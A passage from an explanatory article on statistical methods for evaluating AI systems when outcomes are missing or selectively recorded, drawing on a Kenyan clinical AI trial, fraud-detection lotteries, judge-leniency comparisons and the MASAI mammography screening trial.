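The difference between the arms (AI minus control) is lowest if all the lost control patients and none of the lost AI patients failed, and highest if the reverse is true. It therefore lies between 2.15 − 2.63 = −0.5 percentage points and 3.43 − 2.01 = +1.4 points. Allowing for chance widens the range to about −1.1 to +2.1 points.

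The distance between the bounds is the sum of the two missing shares, 1.3 + 0.6 = 1.9 points, however common the outcome is. If the failure rate were 50% and the trial were designed to detect a fall to 40%, 1.9 points would hardly matter. But failures were so rare here that the trial was designed to detect a fall of one point, and the distance between the bounds is nearly twice that. The 90 lost patients are almost half as many as the 196 recorded failures.

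This is a general problem with rare outcomes, such as serious harms from a chatbot or crashes of an automated car. Losing even 1% of cases can matter when the event rate and the effect are also small. The researchers planned for 10% loss to follow-up. Recruiting extra patients makes up for the lost statistical power, but if 10% of outcomes were missing from each arm, the bounds would be 20 percentage points apart however many patients the trial had.

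Deliberate exclusions widen the bounds in the same way. If we also count as missing the 254 patients who saw several clinicians from one arm, the bounds become −3.0 and +4.0 points. The researchers may well have phone records for these patients. If so, they could remove the extra uncertainty without making any new calls.

A low rate of loss can matter in other designs too. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, studied experiments that pair similar participants and treat one of each pair. When one member is lost, analysts disagree about whether to drop the other. In an experiment with an average of only 1.4% of outcomes missing, this choice changed the estimates by 14% on average. (That is 14% of the estimate, which can be a small amount if the estimate is close to zero.)

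### Lee's trimming bounds

Let Y(1) and R(1) stand for a case's outcome and whether anybody would record it if the case were in the AI arm, and Y(0) and R(0) for the same things in the control arm. As Bai and colleagues show, a complete-case comparison estimates

E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1].

The two averages may cover different people. The first covers people whose outcome would be recorded with the AI, and the second covers people whose outcome would be recorded without it.

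Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, showed how to compare like with like under one assumption. He studied Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. A randomised experiment had made the programme's effect on total earnings easy to estimate. Its effect on hourly wages was harder, because only people with jobs have a wage, and the programme affected who had a job.

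Lee assumed that assignment can change whether an outcome is recorded in only one direction. Since the Kenyan callers reached a smaller share of the AI arm, the assumption there would be that anyone they reached after a visit with AI Consult would also have been reachable after a visit without it. Then the calculation goes as follows:

1. The callers reached 98.72% of the AI arm and 99.38% of the control arm.
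2. A share of (99.38 − 98.72) / 99.38 = 0.67% of the recorded control patients, or 31 people, therefore have a recorded outcome only because they were in the control arm.
3. Nobody knows which 31 they are, so the analyst removes the most extreme 31 in each direction. If all 31 were failures, the control arm's rate is 63 of 4,623, or 1.36%. If none were, it is 94 of 4,623, or 2.03%.
4. The AI arm's rate is 2.17%, so the AI raised the failure rate by between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

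These bounds are about a third as wide as the worst-case bounds, and both are above zero, but they don't show that the AI did harm. They don't account for chance, which could shift either bound by about 0.6 points, and they use raw counts from arms with a different mix of clinics. They also apply only to patients whom the callers would have reached in either arm, so they give no information about how the 61 fared.

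The assumption that the AI affected loss to follow-up in only one direction is also questionable here. Neither the patients nor the callers knew who had the AI, so it could have affected loss only indirectly, through the treatment. The assumption would fail if the AI made some patients harder to reach by referring them to hospital and others easier to reach by sparing them a hospital stay, as it might have. The uneven mix of clinics may also have caused the whole gap in follow-up, in which case the AI never affected who answered the phone and there was no reason to trim anyone.

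In the Job Corps study, the bounds were narrowest at week 90 after assignment. Lee estimated that the programme raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3% that week, although about 54% of people had no recorded wage. There is almost nothing to trim when the two arms have nearly equal employment rates. But as with A/B tests, equal numbers don't guarantee comparable groups, so the bounds could be misleadingly narrow.

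Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, later showed that the one-direction assumption fails for Job Corps. Her method lets the direction differ between people with different characteristics, as long as it is the same for everyone who shares them, and uses those characteristics to tighten the bounds. In another version of the paper, *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), the resulting interval for Job Corps is almost a single number.

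### Tipping points

Another approach, tipping-point analysis, is to find how bad the missing outcomes would have to be to change the conclusion. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes one planned for two drug trials, evoke and evoke+, in which analysts make the filled-in outcomes steadily worse until the main result no longer holds.

For AI Consult, if none of the 29 lost control patients failed, at least 23 of the 61 lost patients must have failed for the raw data to show a statistically significant harm. With 23 failures, the AI arm's rate would be 125 of 4,754, or 2.63%, against 2.01% in the control arm. The difference would be 0.62 points, with a standard error of 0.31 points and a P value of 0.045. With 22 failures, P would be 0.052.

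The number rises if some of the 29 failed as well:

| Failures among the 29 lost control patients | Failures needed among the 61 lost AI patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 (38%) |
| 1 | 24 (39%) |
| 10 | 34 (56%) |
| 29 | 56 (92%) |

The lost AI patients would need a failure rate of at least 38%, about 17 times the rate among the recorded ones. This seems unlikely, though people who ignore two weeks of daily phone calls could be very unusual. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that clustering would multiply the variance by 1.5. Allowing for that makes it even less likely, because at least 30 of the 61 lost patients would need to have failed.

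The missing outcomes can't produce a significant benefit in the raw data. Even if all 29 lost control patients failed and none of the 61 did, P would be about 0.13. The adjusted result could become significant because it already leans towards benefit. Its odds ratio would have to fall from 0.77 to roughly 0.71. By a rough calculation, that would take about seven failures among the 29 (24%) and none among the 61. So the missing outcomes could change the published conclusion of no significant effect to one of benefit somewhat more easily than to one of harm, which isn't obvious from the raw counts.

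Significant results need the same check. *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* describes a trial of the drug rivaroxaban in about 15,000 heart patients. Rivaroxaban reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths (hazard ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96). Because there were concerns about dropouts, statisticians analysed how the result would change if the patients who left had done worse than expected.

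### Delta adjustment and reference-based imputation

Counting failures works for a yes-or-no outcome, while delta adjustment also works for measurements such as blood pressure or a quality-of-life score. The analyst predicts each missing outcome as if it were missing at random, then adds a chosen amount, δ, to the prediction. Analysts usually fill in the data many times with random variation and combine the results (multiple imputation), so that the final interval reflects the uncertainty of the predictions.

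On the Kenyan counts, δ is the number of percentage points by which the failure rate of lost patients exceeds that of recorded patients in the same arm. An arm's overall rate is then r + m × δ. The estimated difference between the arms becomes

0.15 + 0.0128 × δ(AI) − 0.0062 × δ(control),

where 0.0128 and 0.0062 are the missing shares.

| Extra failure rate among lost AI patients | Extra failure rate among lost control patients | AI minus control |
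|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | +0.15 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | +0.22 points |
| 10 points | 0 points | +0.28 points |
| 0 points | 10 points | +0.09 points |
| 30 points | 30 points | +0.35 points |
| 30 points | 0 points | +0.54 points |

The result changes much less when δ is the same in both arms. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*, a trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, added the same constant to the filled-in outcomes of both arms. When both arms lose equal shares of their participants, this doesn't change the estimated difference, however large the constant. An analysis meant to expose a weakness in the result should therefore also let δ differ between the arms.

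Raising δ until the conclusion changes gives a tipping point. *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*, a study of diabetes drugs, calculates it directly as

δ = (1.96 × SE − τ) / f,

where τ is the estimated effect, SE its standard error and f the share of outcomes that are missing. If only the lost AI patients differ, this gives (1.96 × 0.296 − 0.154) / 0.0128, or about 33 points. It is slightly lower than the direct count implies, because the formula ignores the way extra failures increase the standard error.

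Reference-based imputation replaces the choice of δ with an assumption about what happened to people after they left. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that patients lost from the treatment arm went on to do as well as patients in the control (or "reference") arm. White and colleagues suggest similar analyses for a trial of an obesity drug. One assumes that participants who left returned to their original weight, another that they regained half of what they had lost, and a third that those who had been taking the drug regained more than the controls did.

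For AI Consult, this method would give the 61 lost patients the control arm's failure rate of 2.02%, which adds about one failure and leaves the difference between the arms at 0.15 points. In general, the method multiplies the complete-case difference by 1 − m, so it cannot enlarge or reverse an effect. This is cautious when a trial claims a benefit, but it makes the treatment look safer when the concern is harm.

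The assumption behind reference-based imputation doesn't suit this trial very well either. A patient who stops taking an obesity drug loses its effect, but a patient who stops answering the phone has already had a consultation with AI Consult, and any benefit or harm from the treatment remains. The method would suit an AI that helps people over a longer period, such as a coaching app that users delete halfway through. Even then, it assumes that deleting the app returns users to where they would have been without it, which wouldn't be true if the app had taught them something or put them off getting other help.

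### Objections to bounds and sensitivity analysis

Critics often object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. For Job Corps, the bounds on the programme's wage effect ran from −75% to +80%, which is too wide to base a decision on. Lee's trimming bounds for the same data at the end of the four-year follow-up ran from −3.7% to +11.2%, including sampling error. They are narrower because they rely on the one-direction assumption, which Semenova later found to be false, so readers should know which assumptions a narrower interval depends on.

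The width of worst-case bounds measures how much of the answer has to come from assumptions. White and colleagues think best-case and worst-case analyses may be appropriate when the outcome is yes-or-no and only a small proportion is missing, as in the Kenyan trial. More follow-up narrows the bounds without any assumptions. Reaching all 61 patients lost to follow-up in the AI group would have cut the width from 1.9 points to 0.6.

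The objection to delta adjustment is that δ is arbitrary. An analyst can stop at 10 points to get a reassuring answer or go on to 40 to get an alarming one. White and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the sensitivity analyses before anyone sees which patients were in which arm, and summarising the results in the paper's abstract. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest solving for the tipping point when researchers struggle to choose a value. In one of their examples, no possible value of the parameter could reverse the sign of the effect.

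When the tipping point is a possible value, someone still has to judge whether it is plausible, and other data can help. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* works through a simulated example with patients' own ratings of their health. The treatment's benefit stopped being statistically significant if non-responders in the treated group were about 4.7 points worse than predicted, and it disappeared at 7.2 points. Measured background differences between responders and non-responders corresponded to 4 to 6 points, so an unmeasured difference of 4.7 points would be unsurprising, while one of 7.2 is less plausible but still possible.

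The Kenyan researchers could do something similar by using their phone records to compare patients who answered the first call with those who answered only after many. A failure rate of 38% among patients nobody reached would be implausible if the hard-to-reach patients failed 4% of the time, but not if they failed 20% of the time. This comparison would give readers a better basis than guesswork for judging δ, though it can't prove anything about people who never answered.

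### Conformal inference for attrition

*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (Song, April 2026) describes a method intended to give intervals for the outcomes of people who left an experiment, without assuming that those outcomes follow any particular distribution. It builds on conformal inference, a technique for attaching a margin of error to any model's predictions. The analyst trains a model on some participants, tests it on others whose outcomes are known, and widens the predicted ranges until they contain, say, 95% of those known outcomes. If new participants resemble the test group, about 95% of their outcomes should also fall inside the ranges.

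People who leave usually don't resemble those who stay, so Song corrects for differences in their measured characteristics. The method works in two steps:

1. For each participant who stayed, it predicts a range for the outcome they would have had in the other arm. Comparing this with their actual outcome gives a range for the effect of the treatment on them.
2. It learns how these ranges depend on people's characteristics, and extends them to the participants who left, widening them again to allow for error.

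Each step may miss 2.5% of the time, so the final ranges should contain the true effect for about 95% of the people who left. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 participants, they did so with four of the five learning algorithms that Song tried. With 5,000 participants, the ranges from those four contained the true effect nearly 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. A popular form of multiple imputation did much worse, but it assumes normally distributed data, and Song deliberately simulated data that were not normally distributed.

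The method still depends on why people leave. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random, given the measured characteristics and the arm, and that everyone has some chance of staying (positivity). The simulated participants left for reasons that satisfied both conditions. Song defers the case where outcomes are missing not at random to future work.

Song also reanalysed an experiment on online civic education in Tunisia, in which one outcome, support for alternatives to democracy, was missing for 41% of participants. Among those who stayed, the lessons had almost no effect (−0.004). Song's method estimated a much larger effect among those who left (−0.078), which made the effect for everybody −0.034 and statistically significant. Multiple imputation gave +0.003 for those who left and −0.001 for everybody. We can't tell which method was closer without the missing outcomes.

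Song looked for a characteristic that would explain why the lessons affected the people who left so differently, didn't find one, and suggested that unmeasured factors might be responsible. If so, the estimate is unreliable, because unmeasured factors that affect both who leaves and how the lessons work would violate the missing-at-random assumption.

Ranges for individuals would also be of little use in the Kenyan trial. AI Consult could only cause a patient's treatment to fail, prevent it from failing or make no difference. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in each arm, so AI Consult made no difference to this outcome for at least 95% of patients. An interval containing only "no effect" would therefore be right often enough to meet the 95% target, even if the AI doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

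## Weighting recorded cases and leaving some decisions to chance

Worst-case bounds are wide because they use no information about why outcomes are missing. If an evaluator knows how likely each case was to be recorded, they can reweight the recorded cases to get a single estimate instead of a range.

### Inverse probability weighting

Let p(X) be the chance that somebody records the outcome of a case with measured characteristics X. Inverse probability weighting counts each recorded case as 1/p(X) cases. In the coding tool example, 40% of small tasks and 10% of large ones left a record, so each recorded small task counts as 2.5 tasks and each recorded large one as 10. The tool solved 180 of the 200 recorded small tasks and 25 of the 50 recorded large ones. The unweighted success rate was 82%, but the weighted rate is (180 × 2.5 + 25 × 10) / 1,000 = 70%, which is the true rate.

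The general argument takes one line:

E[R × Y / p(X)] = E[P(R = 1 | X, Y) × Y / p(X)] = E[p(X) × Y / p(X)] = E[Y].

The left-hand side can be computed without the missing outcomes, because unrecorded cases have R = 0 and contribute nothing. The first step averages over whether each outcome leaves a record. The next replaces P(R = 1 | X, Y) with p(X), which is correct only if recording depends only on the measured characteristics ("missing at random"). The last step cancels p(X), which is possible only if p(X) is above zero for every kind of case (positivity).

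An evaluator can look for violations of positivity by checking whether some kinds of case have no recorded outcomes. No data can confirm that recording depends only on X, but an evaluator can make this true by choosing at random which outcomes to record. The evaluator then also knows p(X) exactly.

### Cases lost over time

When people can leave at any point, each person's weight depends on their chance of having stayed that long. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chat assistant, and a survey after a month finds 600 satisfied and 400 frustrated. Of the satisfied users, 540 (90%) return for a second month, and the assistant solves the problems of 432. Of the frustrated users, 200 (50%) return, and it solves the problems of 80.

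The raw success rate in the second month is 512/740, or 69%. Weighting each satisfied user by 1/0.9 and each frustrated one by 1/0.5 gives (480 + 160) / 1,000, or 64%. This estimates what the rate would have been if nobody had left.

The chances of staying multiply from month to month. A user who was frustrated after the first month and satisfied after the second had a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of reaching the third, so their weight is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. In general, the weight is 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ), where each p is the chance of staying at that step, given everything recorded about the user up to then.

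Both conditions now have to hold at every step. The first fails if a user quits over a terrible answer given after the last survey, because nothing in the record distinguishes that user from the satisfied ones. The weights can also become very large. A user with a 50% chance of staying each month has a weight of 64 after six months.

### Doubly robust estimation

Analysts can combine weighting with a model that predicts each outcome from X. If m(X) is the prediction, the estimate is the average, over all cases, of

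m(X) + (R / p(X)) × (Y − m(X)).

The second term uses the recorded cases to correct the predictions. Suppose the analyst of the coding tool has the right weights but a poor model that gives every task an 80% chance of success. Small tasks did 10 points better than predicted and large ones 30 points worse, so the weighted correction averages −10 points and the estimate is 70%. With the right predictions (90% and 50%), the corrections average zero even if the weights are wrong, and the estimate is again 70%. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the predictions are right. It fails if both are wrong. For example, combining the 80% prediction with equal weights for all recorded tasks gives 82%, the same as the raw rate.

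*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) derives an estimator of this kind for predicting how well a medical model will work at a new hospital. Its remaining error depends on the product of the errors in its weights and its predictions. If the weights are off by 10% and the predictions by 10 points, the estimate is off by roughly one point.

They tried it on American intensive care records, which contain certain outcomes only if a clinician ordered a particular laboratory test. When they simulated the outcomes, so the true values were known, their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the model's training data. In a further simulation, an unrecorded factor influenced both who had a test and what it would show, and every method, including theirs, became more biased as that factor grew stronger. Double robustness did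 not prevent this because it protects against a badly fitted model, and here both models lacked information they needed.

### Why a fixed threshold defeats weighting

Many systems record outcomes only for cases that score at or above a fixed threshold. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker calculates a score f(X) and observes the outcome Y only if f(X) is at least some threshold τ. A lender that approves every applicant scoring 600 or more, and nobody else, works this way.

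The lender's data meet one requirement for weighting, because recording depends entirely on a score that the lender knows. But p(X) is 1 for everyone above the threshold and 0 for everyone below. Each approved applicant has a weight of 1, so the weighted estimate is the same as the complete-case estimate. The refused applicants would need a weight of 1/0, and they will have no recorded outcomes to weight however long the lender keeps the same rule.

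A prediction model can still estimate outcomes for refused applicants by assuming that the pattern above 600 continues below it. That assumption may be reasonable at 595, but at 400 it is a guess, and the doubly robust formula can't correct it because no outcomes were recorded there.

### Testing a random tenth of the unflagged patients

The hospital whose AI read 10,000 scans can restore positivity by drawing lots. It already tests all 1,000 people the AI flags, of whom 400 are ill. Suppose it also tests a random 10% of the 9,000 unflagged people. On average, those 900 tests will find 10 of the 100 ill people the AI missed. Each counts as ten, so

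estimated sensitivity = 400 / (400 + 10 × 10) = 80%.

The 890 healthy people in the sample count as 8,900, so the specificity is 8,900/9,500, or 94%. Both figures are correct, whereas the hospital's original records gave 93% and 43%.

The estimate is imprecise, however, because it is based on ten people. If the hospital finds exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 50 to 180, so the sensitivity could be from 69% to 89%. Testing 40% of the unflagged people would narrow the sensitivity range to about 76% to 84%, but it would take 3,600 tests.

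The hospital can also make its estimate more precise, with the same 900 tests, by testing a larger share of the people with the highest scores. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed patients are among the 1,000 unflagged people with the highest scores. The hospital could test half of those 1,000 and 5% of the other 8,000. It would expect to find 40 ill people in the first group, each counted as two, and one in the second, counted as 20, for the same total of 100. The standard error falls from about 30 missed patients to 21. *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out a related allocation for estimating how bad a system's worst outcomes are. It ranks groups of cases by how much uncertainty a further outcome would remove per unit of cost.

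The hospital must also use the lottery alone to choose who enters the sample. If it added the people who came back because they felt ill and counted each as ten, it would overestimate the number of missed patients. The same would happen if ill people were more willing than healthy ones to turn up when drawn.

### Clinical models with missing labels

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated several ways outcomes can go missing. They generated 10,000 cases at a time and evaluated a model that predicted each case's true probability of a positive outcome. They then hid some outcomes and recalculated the model's performance.

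| Outcomes that leave a record | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of positive predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (the truth) | 0.84 | 75% | 75% |
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | 75% |
| Mostly those of hard cases | 0.68 | 63% | 63% |
| Mostly those of easy cases | 0.91 | 85% | 85% |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 0.84 | 75% | 61% |
| All positives, half of the negatives | 0.84 | 75% | 86% |

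The same model looks mediocre or excellent depending on whether the hard or the easy cases leave a record. In the last two rows, sensitivity stays correct because the selection removes detected and missed positives in equal proportion. (For the 10,000 scans it didn't, because the hospital tested flagged people far more often than unflagged ones.)

Weighting recovered the true figures in all five simulations, with some loss of precision. In the last two, the probability that a case was recorded depended on the outcome itself, which makes the result less impressive. Corbin and colleagues used the true probabilities, which they had set themselves. A hospital would have to estimate them, and it couldn't do so from the recorded cases alone.

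Corbin and colleagues then turned to a realistic application. Hospitals order many blood tests whose results are easy to predict. The researchers used records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to train three models to predict whether a haematocrit, troponin or sodium test would come back abnormal. If a model predicted either result with near certainty, an alert would advise the doctor not to order the test.

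When doctors follow such an alert and cancel the test, there is no result to show that the alert was right. The tests that still go ahead are those whose results are hard for the model to predict, so a hospital monitoring the model would see its measured performance fall as soon as doctors started to follow it. In simulated deployments on 10,000 past orders for each test, the AUC calculated from recorded results was up to 20% too low. Corbin and colleagues warn that this might lead a hospital to scrap a successful tool.

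Their remedy is to withhold a random share of the alerts. If the software withholds 5%, the doctor orders those tests as usual, and each result counts as 20. The weighted AUC matched the true one on average at every alert threshold and withholding rate they tried, though it varied more between simulations as the withholding rate approached zero.

Doctors would ignore some alerts and order the test anyway, so some results would exist without random selection by the software. Corbin and colleagues treat those results as missing. Doctors ignore alerts for reasons the medical record may not contain, and nobody knows the probability that they will, whereas the software's probability is exactly 5%.

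No doctor saw an alert in this study, so it couldn't show how doctors would respond. They might learn from the alerts and stop requesting predictable tests, and those tests would then never enter the lottery.

### Suspected fraud that companies let through

Payment companies have used this kind of lottery for years. When a company blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explains that if the company ignores this, a model trained a year after the first one went live performs much worse on the available data. This happens mainly because the first model has been blocking the obvious fraud, so the new model's data doesn't include it. People tend to suspect instead that fraudsters have adapted.

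The simplest solution he describes is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. In his invented figures, the model scores a million payments and blocks those above 50:

| | Payments | Outcome known | Fraud among those known | Estimated total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

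The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. If the payments are independent, the 95% confidence interval is only about 88.6% to 89.2%. The hospital's interval was 20 points wide, although it tested twice as large a share. Precision depends on the number of frauds or ill people in the sample, which was 4,000 here and ten at the hospital.

If Stripe lets through 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, regardless of score, much of the cost comes from payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat prefers to let through many payments just above the threshold, fewer at higher scores, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. He imagines a risk team deliberately allowing $10,000 of fraud a month for this purpose. The software logs each payment's score, its chance of going through and what happened to it. Analysts can then use the same log to evaluate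 any number of new models or thresholds, including ones that Stripe has never used.

The drawback is that one payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance has a weight of 10,000. When Stripe plotted its model's performance over a moving 90-day window, the line jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Payments are also not always independent, since a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat advises making one random decision for the whole checkout session.

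Other companies do something similar. *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) reports field tests at Microsoft's online shop that sampled at most 3% of transactions and approved any in the sample that the system had finally rejected. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) says such control groups are common in online retail and suggests favouring transactions that are cheap or that the model is unsure about.

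Insurers, by contrast, find out about fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud. If ten claims arrive in a day and their predicted probabilities add up to 2, a claim with a probability of 0.5 has a 25% chance of investigation. Every claim with a predicted probability above zero has some chance of being investigated, though the least suspicious would have very large weights.

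Random checks also take up staff time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that a company automate a decision only once enough randomly audited cases show it to be safe. In simulations on three public data sets, this rule allowed automation of 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions. Staff still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, because they also had to audit some of the automated ones. For the last data set, audits made up more than half of the staff's reviews. Fewer audits would have reduced the work per case but delayed the start of automation.

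### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, though they don't release defendants at random. The contraction method, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses this near-random assignment together with differences in leniency between judges.

In an invented example, the most lenient judge in a court hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss their court date. Stricter judges release 700 of every 1,000 defendants, and 112 of those miss court. To see whether a risk assessment program could do better than the stricter judges, an analyst takes these steps:

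1. Start with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Have the program rank them by risk, and pretend to jail the riskiest 200. This leaves 700 released, the same number as under the stricter judges.
3. Count how many of those 700 missed court. If 100 of the 200 riskiest had done so, the answer is 180 − 100 = 80.

At the same release rate, 80 people per 1,000 miss court with the program and 112 with the stricter judges. The analyst didn't have to guess anybody's outcome, and the comparison is fair even if judges use unrecorded information, as long as they all get similar cases.

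The judges must hear comparable cases. If the lenient judge mostly hears minor charges, the program will look too good. The lenient judge also needs a large caseload, because the whole estimate depends on that judge's cases. The method can't evaluate a program that would release more than 90% of defendants. If every judge released the same share, there would be no stricter judges to compare with.

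The calculation also assumes that the 100 people the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, so it evaluates the program with that judge's help. Used alone, the program might release 30 of them and jail 30 others instead. In the worst case, all 30 released people would miss court and the total would be 110, still slightly below 112. If the judge had released only 800 people, the group with unknown outcomes would be twice as large and the conclusion might not hold.

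### When decision-makers knew more than the data

If judges or loan officers used unrecorded information and nobody assigned their cases at random, neither weighting nor contraction is justified. An evaluator then can't calculate the error rate of the current decision rule, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that it is sometimes possible to prove that another rule would make fewer errors, whatever the missing outcomes are.

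The proof assumes that the current rule was right about every missing outcome, which is the assumption most favourable to that rule. If another rule still has fewer errors, it would have fewer whatever the missing outcomes were.

In a simplified example, a proposed rule would refuse all 1,000 loan applicants of one type. Loan officers had approved 600 of them for reasons nobody wrote down, and 550 of those repaid. Refusing everyone is wrong in at least 550 cases. Approving everyone is wrong in at most 450, counting the 50 who defaulted and all 400 whose outcomes are missing. Approval is therefore better by at least 100 cases. If the officers had approved only 300 applicants and 280 had repaid, approval could be wrong in up to 720 cases and refusal in as few as 280, so we couldn't tell from the data which was better.

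In this simple setting, the evaluator can only prove that the rule should change if more than half of all cases are recorded mistakes. The paper addresses the harder problem of two groups of people, looking for a single alternative that is more accurate for both without widening the gap between their rates of favourable decisions. This matters in American employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests equally well.

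The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes and these measures of accuracy and fairness. Failing to find a better rule doesn't show that the current one is good, because the test resolves every uncertainty in the current rule's favor. The theorem also still needs positivity, in that it requires both good and bad recorded outcomes for every type of case, which a lender with a fixed threshold doesn't have.

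### The ethics of deciding by chance

Leaving some decisions to chance solves the statistical problem, but some people then get a decision that the system rates as worse for them or for others. This objection is strongest where a decision can deprive someone of liberty or life. D'Amour points out that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also limit what evaluators may try.

Nobody could justify withdrawing life support at random from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest to find out who would have recovered. A lottery that only prolonged treatment would be easier to defend, but it would sometimes override families who had decided to stop. We will therefore probably never learn whether the patients taken off life support would have recovered. Shen and colleagues note that doctors' decisions may depend on unmeasured factors at the bedside, which makes statistical corrections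 hard to justify too.

Many lotteries risk much less harm. In the 10,000-scan example, some people randomly get an extra test and nobody loses anything, unless the test is invasive or raises a false alarm. When the Stanford software withholds an alert, the patient has a blood test that the doctor was already going to order. A payment company can calculate the losses from the fraud it lets through, and it should cover them itself, since otherwise they fall on the shop that sold the goods.

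Another reply is to leave only borderline cases to chance. If a lender is almost indifferent between approving and refusing an applicant, tossing a coin costs it little on average. It may benefit applicants too, because a lender that never tests its refusals can go on wrongly refusing the same kind of person for years. But the stakes can be high even in borderline cases. A defendant on the borderline between release and jail may lose months of freedom if jailed, and a victim may suffer if the defendant is released.

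The hospital learns less if it limits the lottery to some of the unflagged people. If it draws its sample only from the 1,000 with the highest scores, it can estimate that lowering the threshold to include them all would find about 80 more ill people and cause 920 more false alarms. That is enough to decide whether to move the threshold. But the other 8,000 people would again have no chance of a test, so the hospital still couldn't estimate what share of ill people its AI finds.

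## Evaluation designs that obtain outcomes independently of the AI

Weighting and lotteries help correct a record that the AI has already influenced. An evaluator can avoid much of that work by getting outcomes from a source the AI can't affect, such as a cancer registry, a second doctor or an outside check on finished software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four AI models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but, according to an external check, solved the problem in only 44% of them.

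Few medical AI products have had a test of this kind. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

### Cancers that surface between screening rounds

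The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*) combined random assignment with an outcome that doesn't depend on the AI. A computer assigned each mammogram to an arm after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the assignment. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, an AI program scored each one from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, about 92% of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

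By the interim analysis, the program had failed to score 306 women's mammograms, which radiologists then read in the usual way. Lång and colleagues still counted these women in the AI arm, as intention-to-treat requires.

At that stage, screening had found about a fifth more cancers in the AI arm. The weakness of that count is that the AI influences which women radiologists recall for more tests, and screening finds cancers only in women who are recalled. If an AI led radiologists to recall twice as many women, screening would probably find more cancers, including some that would never have caused harm.

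The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These cancers are typically found because a woman has symptoms, regardless of how the AI assessed her mammogram. A normal result might lead some women to ignore a lump, but this should affect both arms about equally, since the women didn't know which arm they were in.

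Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
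|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard. Low use of a product can make such a conclusion too easy to reach, but the AI scored more than 99% of the mammograms in its arm at the interim analysis.

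The ecancer article also says that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that, because chance could easily produce the difference between 82 and 93 cases (P = 0.41). *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the trial wasn't large enough to show superiority. Better reading can also prevent only some interval cancers, because others grow too fast or don't show up on a mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% had looked highly suspicious at the previous screening. At that rate, even perfect reading might have prevented only 19 to 28 of the 93 in the control arm.

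### What MASAI leaves open

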